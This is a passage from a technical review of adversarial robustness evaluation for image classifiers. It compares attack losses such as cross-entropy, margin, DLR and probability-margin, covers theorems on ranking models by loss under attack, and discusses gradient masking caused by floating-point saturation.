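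Simon-Gabriel and colleagues take this as evidence that large gradients are a main cause of vulnerability. The evidence is good for the networks and budgets they tested, but the relation cannot hold for all networks. Multiplying a network's logits by ten changes its average gradient norm but not its vulnerability, which would move the network off the curve. The tested networks probably stay on the curve because they share a design, a data set and a training loss, so their logits have similar scales. The relation must also flatten at larger budgets, because vulnerability cannot exceed 100% while the gradient norm has no upper limit. A budget of 0.5% of the pixel range is about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

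Recent theory helps explain why robust networks have small gradients. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) studies two-class networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The training objective is the ordinary loss plus a term for how far an attacker can push the network's output towards the wrong class. If the loss is the absolute difference between output and label, this is equivalent to adversarial training, and for other losses it is closely related.

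As the budget shrinks and the network and data set grow at suitable rates, adversarial training selects, from the classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss, one that minimises the average dual norm of the output's gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. In experiments, adversarial training also systematically reduced the average l1 norm. The theory concerns the gradient of the network's output, so it avoids the shrinkage that confidence causes in the gradient of the cross-entropy. But it explains only why adversarial training lowers the gradient norm, and does not predict how many errors remain at a given norm.

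### The relation shifts during training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tracked these quantities during training, using the enlarged 256-pixel images and the very small PGD budget (about 0.2/255) described earlier. The networks had eight convolutional layers.

The error rate on unperturbed test images fell throughout training. The mean cross-entropy on the same images also fell at first, but after roughly 40 to 50 passes through the data it began to rise steeply in networks with little or no PGD training, even though their error rate was still falling.

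Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier work by Soudry and colleagues. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by making its logits larger. Larger logits reduce the already small loss on correctly classified test images, but increase the loss on misclassified ones roughly in proportion to the size of the logits.

For example, suppose that a two-class network classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, each with a margin of 2, and gets the other ten wrong, each with a margin of −1. The mean cross-entropy is 0.25. Further training triples every logit and corrects one of the ten errors, so that 91 inputs now have a margin of 6 and nine have a margin of −3. The error rate falls from 10% to 9%, but the mean cross-entropy rises to 0.28.

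Tripling the logits also makes the loss rise more for the same error, as with the rescaled cat pictures. A perturbation that moves an input from a margin of 2 to −1 under the original logits raises its loss by 1.19 before the tripling and by 3.05 after it.

Measurements by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues fit this account. They compared the last 20 epochs (passes through the data) of training with the 20 epochs that had the lowest test cross-entropy, where early stopping would have ended training. Loss rise and accuracy drop were closely related in both periods, but a given loss rise corresponded to a different accuracy drop at early stopping than at the end of training, even for networks of the same design on the same data.

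The accuracy drop stayed almost perfectly proportional to vulnerability, with the same ratio in both periods, and the gradient norm kept its stable relation to the loss rise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues infer that the gap between loss rise and vulnerability comes mainly from the difference between cross-entropy and the 0-1 loss. If the first-order approximation or the definition of vulnerability were mainly responsible, one of those two relations should have changed too.

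The rising test loss was still a useful warning. The error rate under attack, the vulnerability, the loss rise and the gradient norm all followed curves much like that of the cross-entropy on unperturbed test images. A network that trained past its lowest test loss could gain some ordinary accuracy, but it became considerably more vulnerable, so early stopping worked as a mild defence. (PGD-trained networks can also lose robust accuracy on test images late in training, a problem called robust overfitting, which *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds to be worse at larger budgets.)

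On the training images, by contrast, the error rate, the cross-entropy and the loss rise all kept falling after the first epochs, and the loss rise was much smaller than on the test images.

### Which losses always rank models correctly?

Researchers who compare two models by average loss under attack assume that the model with the lower loss also makes fewer errors. Le and colleagues prove that this is guaranteed only when the loss amounts to counting errors.

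Their attacker can replace the distribution of labelled inputs with any other within a Wasserstein distance of ε, but may not change any labels. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it depends on an exponent p. With p = ∞, no input may move farther than ε, which is the usual perturbation budget. With a finite p, the limit applies to the average of the distances raised to the power p, so the attacker can leave some inputs alone and move others farther than ε. The robust error is the highest error rate the attacker can reach.

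Theorem 1 states that ranking models by their worst-case average loss agrees with ranking them by robust error, for every data set, every budget and every pair of models, if and only if

loss = b_y + a × (0-1 loss), with a > 0

The offset b_y may depend on the true label y but not on the model. The attacker cannot change the labels, so the offsets add the same amount to every model's average and do not affect comparisons between models. The same condition applies when there is no attack.

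Le and colleagues prove that no other loss works by showing that any departure from this form allows a counterexample. With a data set of one input, the loss on a wrong prediction must be higher than the loss on a right one. They then suppose that two right predictions can have different losses. A model that gets a small enough share of its inputs wrong, and has the lower of these two losses on the rest, has a lower average loss than a model that gets every input right at the higher loss.

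Models A and B above have this structure. Model A has a loss of 0.65 on every input. Model B has a loss of 0.05 on its correct inputs and 5.05 on its errors. Its average loss is lower than A's as long as its error rate is below (0.65 − 0.05)/(5.05 − 0.05), or 12%, and its error rate is 10%.

For a higher mean loss to always mean more errors, all errors must also have the same loss. Suppose two models are tested on 100 inputs. One makes 60 errors with a loss of 0.7 each, and the other makes 40 errors with a loss of 5 each. If both have a loss of 0.05 on every other input, the model with more errors has the lower mean loss, 0.44 compared with 2.03. Finally, the extra loss from an error must be the same for every label. Otherwise, a model could offset many errors that each add little loss by avoiding a few that each add a lot.

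For the version with an attack, Le and colleagues place the data points far apart and give each model constant scores in a wide region around each point. With p = ∞, the attacker cannot leave these regions, so it cannot change any prediction and the problem reduces to the one without an attack. The wrong rankings therefore come from averaging a loss that varies among correct predictions or among incorrect ones, and would occur even if the attacker always found the worst possible inputs.

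### How wrong can the ranking be?

Theorem 2 shows that, at any positive budget, a model with a robust error as close to 100% as desired can have a lower worst-case loss than a model with no robust error on the same data set. The theorem covers cross-entropy and the margin, DLR and hinge losses, among others.

For the usual perturbation budget, the construction needs only two data points, which have the same label and lie 3ε apart. In a two-class version, let 90% of the data sit at one point, x₀, and 10% at the other. The fragile model gives the true class a probability of 99% everywhere except at a single point at distance ε from x₀, where it gives 49.9%. The attacker moves the data at x₀ to that point, which causes a robust error of 90% and a mean loss of 0.9 × 0.695 + 0.1 × 0.010 = 0.63. The robust model gives the true class a probability of 51% everywhere, so it never makes an error,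 but its mean loss is higher, at 0.67.

The theorem applies even to the margin loss, for which a single threshold separates correct predictions from wrong ones. A loss with such a threshold shows whether each prediction is correct, but averaging discards that information, so the average is still not a reliable way to rank models.

Both theorems concern the level of the loss under attack, not the loss rise. In the two-point example, the fragile model's mean loss rises from 0.01 to 0.63 and the robust model's does not rise, so ranking them by loss rise gives the correct order. This ranking can also fail: models A and B start from the same loss, and ranking them by loss rise gives the wrong order.

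The theorems allow any models and any data, including models whose scores change abruptly at a single point. They prove that such reversals exist but do not show how often they occur among trained networks.

### Trained networks ranked in opposite orders

Le and colleagues looked for reversals among trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. They compared a robust ResNet-18, which correctly classifies 84.59% of unperturbed images, with eight other models at a budget of 8/255. For each image, they collected a few candidate points and computed both the worst-case error and the worst-case cross-entropy over those points.

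On the full test set, at least one of the eight models is more accurate under attack than the ResNet-18 but has a higher cross-entropy. This holds at all three exponents tested, p = 1, 2 and ∞.

The choice of candidate points limits this result. The search follows the gradient of a rival class's lead over the true class until the predicted label changes, then repeatedly halves the last step to find a misclassified point as close as possible to the boundary. For each image where the search succeeds, the only available losses are therefore the original one and one just past a tie between the two classes. PGD would usually push the loss much higher. The candidates also miss some errors, since they leave the ResNet-18 with 58.54% accuracy at p = ∞, while AutoAttack reduces it to 55.54%. The comparison shows that the two measures can disagree over the same set of points, but it does not establish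 which model would have the higher loss under an attack that maximises the loss.

In a further set of comparisons, loss and accuracy disagree as much as possible. For each of the eight pairs, Le and colleagues chose one unmodified test image that one model misclassifies and the other classifies correctly at every candidate point. The model that misclassifies the image has the lower cross-entropy, which is possible with ten classes because right and wrong predictions can both have losses between ln 2 and ln 10. They also made sure that the attacker could not raise either model's loss by switching to another candidate. The model with the higher loss in each pair is therefore 100% accurate, and the other is 0% accurate.

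These examples are real outputs of trained networks, but each data set is a single image chosen to produce the reversal. They illustrate Theorem 2 but provide no evidence about typical test sets.

### Loss and accuracy across larger sets of models

When models share a training recipe, the average loss can predict robust accuracy very well. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. For the networks trained on images from one generator, they fitted a straight line to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

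accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss

The line accounts for 98% of the variation in accuracy. A loss lower by 0.1 corresponds to an accuracy higher by about 7.5 points.

The loss in this formula is the TRADES loss rather than plain cross-entropy under attack. It adds the cross-entropy on the original image to five times a measure of how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities. The networks all belong to one family, and Bartoldson and colleagues used each one only at the point where its loss was lowest. This choice probably helps the formula fit, since it excludes the late stage of training in which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the relation shift.

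Bartoldson and colleagues used the line to forecast the ceiling for robustness on CIFAR-10. Their scaling law predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. With an unlimited network size and unlimited data of perfect quality, the predicted loss levels off at 0.48, which the line converts into an accuracy of 90%. Their best network reached 74%, so the forecast extends the line about 16 points beyond any model they had trained. If the relation between loss and accuracy stops being linear in that range, the ceiling will not be 90%.

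In a smaller and more recent experiment, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compares small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Half of the training loss came from PGD examples, with an l-infinity budget of either 0.1 or 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table matches the two mean losses to the models on the assumption that Durgule lists both in the same order.

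| Training budget | Mean loss, attack at 0.1 | Accuracy, attack at 0.1 | Accuracy, attack at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.440 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule concludes that the mean loss is an unreliable sign of robustness because the mean losses are close together while the accuracies differ by almost 60 points. But the losses come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, and the 60-point gap comes from attacks at 0.2. At 0.1, the accuracies are also close together, so similar losses are to be expected. A fair test would need the losses at 0.2.

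Under the attack at 0.1, however, the model trained at 0.1 has a lower mean loss than the model trained at 0.2 but makes slightly more errors. Durgule measured the losses only on images that each model had classified correctly before the attack. Of those images, the attack makes the model trained at 0.1 get about 15% wrong and the model trained at 0.2 about 11%. A likely reason is that training at a larger budget makes a network less confident, which raises its loss slightly on many images without changing the predicted labels, as in model A. The difference is small, though, and the loss comes from an attack with one random start while the accuracy comes from the worst of three.

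Loss rises are also hard to compare because each depends on where the loss started. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes networks that had already trained against l2 attacks and then trained further against an attack that distorts the image's geometry. The loss rise, which is the gap between the loss under attack and the loss on unperturbed images, grew in every run. Without an added penalty on the network's sensitivity to attacks, it grew because the loss under attack rose while the ordinary loss fell. With the penalty, both losses fell, but the ordinary loss fell faster. By the bound at the start of this section, the maximum number of errors the attack could cause therefore increased without the penalty and decreased with it.

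## When does maximising the loss miss an existing error?

The standard attack maximises cross-entropy, which serves as an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. Raising this bound does not necessarily cause an error, so Robey and colleagues call the attack misaligned with its goal. They give two examples in which an attacker who maximises cross-entropy misses an existing error.

### Two counterexamples

Their first example extends to K classes the earlier ten-class comparison, in which a right prediction had a higher loss than a wrong one. Robey and colleagues call the numbers logits, but their loss formulas treat them as probabilities. There are K classes, the first is the true one, and s is a small number:

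A = (1/K + s, 1/K − s, 1/K, …, 1/K)

B = (0.5 − s, 0.5 + s, 0, …, 0)

With ten classes and s = 0.01, the prediction is right at A with a loss of 2.21 and wrong at B with a loss of 0.71, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and misses the error at B. This happens only when s is less than half of 0.5 − 1/K, which is impossible with two classes.

Unlike the first example, a second one in the same paper shows a classifier that can produce both outputs within one budget. This linear classifier takes two input values, x₁ and x₂, and computes the logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for classes 1, 2 and 3. The original input is (0, −1), its true class is 1, and the attacker has an l2 budget of 0.8.

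| Input | Logits | Probability of class 1 | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.576 | 0.551 | Right |
| Highest cross-entropy, (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.379 | 0.970 | Right |
| Largest lead for class 3, (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.399 | 0.920 | Wrong |

Raising x₂ alone lowers the true class's logit as fast as possible and keeps the two wrong classes' logits equal, so both gain probability. Moving diagonally lowers the true logit less, but it raises class 3's logit at the expense of class 2's. Cross-entropy depends on the combined probability of the wrong classes, which is higher when only x₂ is raised. An error requires a single wrong class to have a higher logit than the true class, which happens only with the diagonal move. The nearest error is 0.71 away, so a perfect cross-entropy attack misses it at every budget between 0.71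 and 1.

The failure also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all three logits changes no prediction, but it moves the highest cross-entropy within the budget to about (0.48, −0.36) and its mirror image, both of which the classifier gets wrong. Larger logits give the highest-scoring wrong class more of the weight in the sum, so raising the loss becomes more like reducing the margin.

### How large can the loss be without an error?

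With two classes, cross-entropy always rises as the margin falls, so the perturbation that maximises the loss also minimises the margin. An attacker that finds this maximum will therefore also find an error if one exists.

With more than two classes, maximising the loss can miss an existing error only if the highest loss within the budget is at least ln 2 and below ln K, where K is the number of classes. Every misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, and if the error is missed, the model classifies the input with the highest loss correctly, so that loss is below ln K. The range is 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 for a thousand. Robey and colleagues write that the surrogate loss can be arbitrarily large without an error, but for cross-entropy this requires the number of classes to grow, as it does in their first example.

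The size of a missed error is also limited. If another class leads the true class by ln(K − 1) or more in logits anywhere within the budget, the loss there is at least ln K, so the input with the highest loss must also be an error. A perfect cross-entropy attack can therefore miss only errors with smaller leads, which for ten classes means below 2.20. In the three-class example, the limit is 0.69 and the largest available lead is 0.13.

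The problem therefore mostly affects defended models. An attack on an undefended network often drives the loss far beyond ln K, but defended networks are less confident and change less under attack. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) examined 19 defended CIFAR-10 models and found an average confidence of 0.67, excluding four with unusually high or low confidence. A correct prediction with that confidence has a loss of about 0.4, and a moderate rise takes it into the range where maximising the loss can miss an error.

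### Losses that are positive only for errors

An attacker can avoid the misalignment by maximising a loss whose sign indicates whether the input is misclassified, such as the margin loss used in Carlini and Wagner's attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the global maximum of this loss is positive if an adversarial example exists.

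The targeted version replaces the largest rival logit in the margin with the logit of a chosen class t. Carlini and Wagner's own targeted version, as Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, give it, minimises

max(largest logit other than f_t − f_t, −κ)

The constant κ sets the margin by which the target class must lead every other class. Once the target reaches this margin, increasing its lead does not lower the loss further.

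The DLR loss also has the right sign, but its denominator, the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, causes trouble in a targeted attack. If the true class ranks first and the target third, the ratio is always −1 and has no slope. Croce and Hein therefore use a different denominator:

targeted DLR = −(f_c − f_t) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits)

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, take the difference between probabilities instead of logits:

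probability margin loss = q_j − q_c, where j is the most likely wrong class

The loss q_j − q_c is the model's probability for the leading rival class minus its probability for the true class. Its gradient is q_c times the gradient of the cross-entropy plus q_j times the gradient of ln q_j. The first term moves the image away from the true class, and the second moves it towards the rival. Without the weights q_c and q_j, the sum would be the gradient of the ordinary margin loss on the logits.

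These are the values of the four losses in the three-class example:

| Loss | Original | Highest cross-entropy | Misclassified input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Margin loss | −1.00 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| DLR | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.12 |
| Probability margin | −0.36 | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Only cross-entropy is higher for the correctly classified input in the middle column than for the misclassified input. DLR is the same in the first two columns because the two wrong classes stay tied.

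### One search for each wrong class

Even when a loss has its maximum at a misclassified input, the search may not reach it. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows how gradient ascent on the margin loss can fail even in one dimension. Suppose a linear classifier has three classes and a single input value. Within the attack's budget, raising the value brings class 1's score closer to the true class's score but not past it, while lowering the value brings class 2's score past it. The margin loss then has a peak at each end of the allowed range, and a random start in the upper half climbs to the upper peak, where the input is still classified correctly. With two random starts, the attack succeeds 75% of the time, or 25% in a more lopsided version.

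To find errors that maximising the loss can miss, MultiTargeted runs a separate search for each wrong class j, maximising f_j − f_c. In the one-dimensional example, it always succeeds, because the search for class 2 moves down from any starting point.

Gowal and colleagues repeated the test on a million random three-class linear classifiers. When an error existed, ordinary PGD with two starts found it 96.16% of the time. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes could overtake the true class. For any given image, a good classifier has few wrong classes that can do this, so ordinary PGD is least reliable where the model is hardest to fool.

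For linear models, Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best perturbation if the allowed region is convex and each wrong class gets at least one start. The difference between two logits is linear in such a model, so ascent from any start reaches its maximum over the region. The largest of these maxima across the wrong classes is the maximum of the margin loss. Ascent directly on the margin loss or cross-entropy can stop at a lower peak, because both are convex functions of the input and a convex function can have several separate peaks on the edge of a region.

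Robey and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers any classifier. It concerns the highest value of

f_j(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ), over all wrong classes j and all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A perturbation within the budget causes an error only if this value is positive, in which case the perturbation that attains it does so. The attacker can therefore replace the original 0-1 problem with K − 1 differentiable ones, solve each separately and keep the best result, without missing an existing error.

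Robey and colleagues present Proposition 1 as extending the earlier theorem from linear models to deep networks. But the theorem guarantees that the search finds the maximum for linear models, while Proposition 1 only describes what follows if the search finds it. Nobody has such a guarantee for deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues construct some examples in which ordinary PGD beats MultiTargeted and others in which MultiTargeted beats PGD.

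The attack that Robey and colleagues build on the proposition is called BETA, for "best targeted attack".

1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class.
2. For each class j, compute the gradient of f_j − f_c and take a step uphill with a standard optimiser, such as RMSprop, which adapts the step for each input value.
3. Project each perturbation back into the budget and the valid pixel range, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
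4. Return the perturbation with the largest final value of f_j − f_c.

Each step requires nine gradients for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues suggest trying only the wrong classes with the highest logits. This saves time, but the equivalence no longer holds, because an omitted class may be the one that could get a higher logit than the correct class.

### What the choice of loss does to measured accuracy

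Croce and Hein ran the same search with different losses on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. With APGD, the models' average robust accuracy was 54.00% under cross-entropy, 49.46% under the margin loss and 48.53% under DLR. The best version of PGD with a fixed step size gave 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47%, so changing the loss mattered more than improving the step size. But these averages include several models on which cross-entropy fails because its gradients vanish, a separate problem that the next section covers.

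Results on more recent models are a better guide to the usual difference. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked defended WideResNet-28-10 networks with 100 steps of APGD at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy, with running time in seconds in brackets.

| Data set | Accuracy, no attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR |
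|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.44% | 70.28% (272) | 68.23% (276) | 67.29% (1,938) |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.58% | 44.06% (213) | 39.59% (216) | 38.81% (1,241) |
| TinyImageNet | 65.19% | 37.43% (648) | 32.52% (647) | 31.28% (3,294) |

On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the cross-entropy attack missed an existing error on at least 6% of all test images. The targeted attack takes five to seven times as long as the others. Under an l2 budget of 128/255, the choice of loss made little difference. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 84.45% under the cross-entropy attack and 83.63% under the targeted attack. Croce and Hein also found only marginal differences for l2.

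The gap between DLR and the targeted attack, about one point on each data set, must come from the search, because a perfect DLR attack would find every error. The gap between cross-entropy and DLR, two to five points, could come from misalignment, a worse search or both. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to check whether the missed images end with losses between ln 2 and ln K, but these comparisons don't include those losses.

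The gap grows with the number of classes, from 10 to 100 to 200, as misalignment would predict. But the pattern does not hold on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Xie and colleagues ran PGD on 11 defended ImageNet models, and cross-entropy found more errors than DLR on eight of them and more than the margin loss on three. A perfect margin attack cannot find fewer errors than a perfect cross-entropy attack, so on those models PGD must have failed more often when maximising the better-aligned loss. Schwinn and colleagues saw similar reversals on CIFAR-10. On one model, cross-entropy left accuracy at 50.13%, the margin loss at 51.07% and DLR at 51.29%.

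The results for BETA also suggest that searching class by class is decisive. With 30 steps and one start per class, BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models and ran about five times as fast. Targeted APGD with the same number of steps matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. The two attacks use different optimisers and scale their losses differently, but both search each class separately.

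MultiTargeted lowered robust accuracy to 44.03% on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, compared with 45.8% in the original tests, and to 88.36% on their MNIST network. Gowal and colleagues reached a slightly lower 88.21% on the MNIST network with ordinary PGD after tuning its optimiser, step size and loss, so tuning, like running separate searches, can make up for a poor search.

The probability margin loss beat cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss on all 29 models that Xie and colleagues tested, with both PGD and APGD. Its advantage over the best of the other three was mostly 0.1 to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and averaged 1.2 points on ImageNet. Their full attack, the probability margin attack (PMA), runs for 100 steps. For the first 25, it either only raises the probability of the most likely wrong class or only lowers that of the true class. For the remaining 75, it maximises the difference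 between the wrong class's probability and the true class's. PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model, and Xie and colleagues reported that it took 3% of AutoAttack's running time on CIFAR-10.

### Why cross-entropy is a good way to start

Several of the strongest single attacks begin with cross-entropy and then switch. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, spent the first half of a 100-step PGD run on one loss and the second half on another. These are their results for a defended ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

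| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 52.24% |
| Margin loss only | 52.59% |
| Margin loss, then cross-entropy | 50.95% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin loss | 50.29% |
| Separate 50-step runs, counting either success | 50.75% |

Starting with cross-entropy worked better than the reverse order on all 15 CIFAR-10 models tested. Switching losses partway through a run also beat running each loss separately, so besides catching different images, the first phase gives the second a better starting point. Combining the margin loss with DLR, which follows much the same directions, gave no improvement.

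Ozbulak and colleagues offer one explanation that applies to targeted attacks. When the model is confident in the current class, a step based on the cross-entropy gradient lowers that class's logit and raises the target's, so the attack starts faster than one that only raises the target's logit. The gradient then shrinks as the model becomes less certain. This explanation cannot fully account for the PGD results, because PGD's step length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, and the margin loss also acts on both logits.

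The direction of the gradient is a more likely reason. The margin loss tracks the wrong class with the highest logit, which may not be the one with the nearest boundary. Antoniou and colleagues give an example using a linear classifier with two input values. At the original input, the logits are 0.105, −0.442 and −0.488, and class 1 is the true class. Class 2 has the second-highest logit, but its boundary is 0.72 away, while that of class 3 is only 0.50 away. The paper's l2 budget of 0.4 is too small for any error, but the example works with a budget of 0.6. The margin attack then moves towards class 2 and gets stuck at the edge of the budget with the prediction still correct. Cross-entropy gives both wrong classes nearly equal weight at first, so the attack moves in a direction that raises both their logits relative to that of class 1. Class 3 gains weight as it catches up, and the attack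 ends at an error.

Robey and colleagues' three-class example shows the opposite weakness. Maximising cross-entropy stops halfway between two wrong classes, where neither scores higher than the correct class. An attacker who switches to the margin loss at that point targets one of them and reaches an error. Cross-entropy therefore suits the early steps, when it isn't clear which wrong class to target, and the margin loss suits the later ones.

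A very short first phase can be enough. Al-Najjar and Jelasity used cross-entropy only for the gradient that APGD computes before its main loop, and DLR for everything after that. This lowered robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network above from 68.23% to 67.67%, and on TinyImageNet from 32.52% to 31.44%. The reverse order gave 69.55% and 36.45%. A refined version adds a few steps at the start that push the image away from the class currently ranked tenth. It gave 67.44% and 31.40%, within 0.15 points of the targeted attack, with the computation of an untargeted one.

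### Errors that only some attacks find

AutoAttack combines four attacks because each can miss errors that another finds. The first two are APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with the targeted DLR loss, which tries nine target classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and also tries nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image by random search and uses no gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

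Untargeted attacks tend to lead to the same few wrong classes. Schwinn and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 models with untargeted DLR. On average, the models classified 243 of about 1,000 cat images as dogs and the same number of dog images as cats, but only two dog images as cars. Some of this surely reflects which errors exist, because dogs look more like cats than like cars. But an attack that always moves towards the most likely wrong class will also miss errors that lead to other classes.

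Schwinn and colleagues designed a loss called Jitter to make the search more varied. It measures the Euclidean distance between the model's probabilities, computed from rescaled logits, and the correct answer, with random noise added to the probabilities. Attacks using Jitter found more errors than those using cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR on all 19 models, usually by 0.1 to 2.3 points. A varied search can evidently make up for an imperfect loss, since the distance itself is no better aligned with errors than cross-entropy. Without the rescaling and noise, it is 0.94 for the correctly classified output A in Robey and colleagues' first example and 0.72 for the misclassified output B.

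Xie and colleagues ran PMA on ten CIFAR-10 models, then measured how many more errors each of 16 other attacks found. Adding a cross-entropy attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points. Adding targeted APGD helped most, lowering it by 0.05 to 0.52 points, which is further evidence that errors missed by untargeted attacks often lie towards less likely classes. PMA and targeted APGD together lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack on all 29 models tested, in a quarter of the time.

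For nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models, running all 17 attacks gave a robust accuracy only 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure. For the remaining model, which Xie and colleagues list as "Mixing", accuracy fell from 68.06% to 67.07%, so AutoAttack had missed errors on about 100 of the 10,000 test images.

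## Why does the loss sometimes barely rise on a model that is easy to fool?

An attack can fail to raise the loss even when misclassified inputs lie within the budget. This happens when the model's gradients give the attacker no useful direction, a condition called gradient masking. A model with masked gradients looks robust under PGD but fails under a better attack. Causes include rounding in the computer's arithmetic and preprocessing steps that have no derivative.

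### Saturated probabilities

Suppose we multiply all the model's logits by 100, so that the cat picture from the first section has logits of 200, 100 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0. No prediction changes, and turning "cat" into "dog" still takes a budget of about 14/255, but the cross-entropy behaves very differently.

| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Exact cross-entropy | In single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
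| Original | 200, 100, 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0 |
| Smaller change | 160, 140, 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| Larger change | 140, 160, 0 | 20 | 20 |

Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1 in the first two rows. The computed loss therefore stays at zero while the margin shrinks by four fifths, then jumps to 20 once the label has changed.

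The gradient nearly vanishes too, because it weights each wrong class by that class's probability. For dog, that probability is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, barely above the smallest positive number that single precision can represent. Fox's weight, about 10⁻⁸⁷, rounds to zero. If the top two logits were 104 apart instead of 100, dog's weight would also round to zero, and PGD would never move from its starting point.

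The attack on the multiplied logits fails because the gradient is too small for the computer to represent. PGD uses only the gradient's direction, so in exact arithmetic the small size would not matter, and the attack would raise dog's logit relative to cat's, as an attack on the margin loss does.

Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), calculate how large the gap between the top two logits must be for the cross-entropy gradient to vanish. The threshold is 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision and 744.44 in double precision. For Neural level sets, a defended CIFAR-10 network, the gaps are in the thousands. The network classifies 81.30% of unperturbed images correctly, and 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.12%. The same attack with the margin loss, which contains no exponentials,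 lowered it to 40.07%.

Yu and Xu keep the cross-entropy but rescale the logits. Before computing each gradient, their attack divides every logit by the current gap between the top two, treating the gap as a constant when differentiating. The top two logits then always differ by 1. In the cat example, the multiplied logits return to 2, 1 and 0, and the weights of dog and fox return to 0.245 and 0.090. With this loss, called MIFPE, accuracy on the Neural level sets network fell to 40.06%, close to the lowest known figure of 39.77%.

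### Does rounding explain the smaller gains?

MIFPE also beat plain cross-entropy on models with small logit gaps. On a network trained with hypersphere embedding, which has gaps below 1, switching from cross-entropy to MIFPE lowered accuracy under attack from 61.43% to 53.85%. On a network trained with TRADES, which has gaps mostly below 10, accuracy fell from 55.21% to 53.22%. Yu and Xu attribute these gains to smaller rounding errors.

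Their own experiments give reason to doubt the rounding explanation. They repeated PGD on the TRADES network in half, single and double precision, and its measured accuracy hardly changed. Double precision makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller than single precision does, so if rounding were the main problem, using it should have lowered the measured accuracy.

A more likely explanation is that rescaling changes the gradient's direction. Far from the decision boundary, dividing by the large gap evens out the probabilities, so several wrong classes contribute. As the attack nears the boundary, the gap shrinks and dividing by it leaves only the runner-up with much weight. If the cat picture's logits are 1.55, 1.45 and 0, fox has a weight of 0.10 under plain cross-entropy and less than a millionth after rescaling. An attack using MIFPE therefore begins much like cross-entropy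 and ends much like the margin loss, the order that worked best for Antoniou and colleagues.

In a 2025 follow-up, Yu and colleagues calculate the best gap instead of fixing it at 1. Let T be the gap after rescaling and p the top class's probability. The part of the gradient that raises the runner-up relative to the top class is proportional to T(1 − p). Since the rounding error has a fixed upper limit, the relative error is smallest when T(1 − p) is largest. With two classes, T(1 − p) equals T/(1 + e^T), which peaks at T = 1.28.

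The peak value is 0.278, compared with 0.269 at T = 1, so the fixed gap was already close to the best choice in that case. The new loss recomputes T at every step, but it lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.19 points more than MIFPE did. On both ImageNet models, it was slightly less effective than MIFPE.

### Ordinary networks can mask their gradients too

In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) identified three causes of similar failures in networks not designed to resist attack, and proposed a remedy for each.

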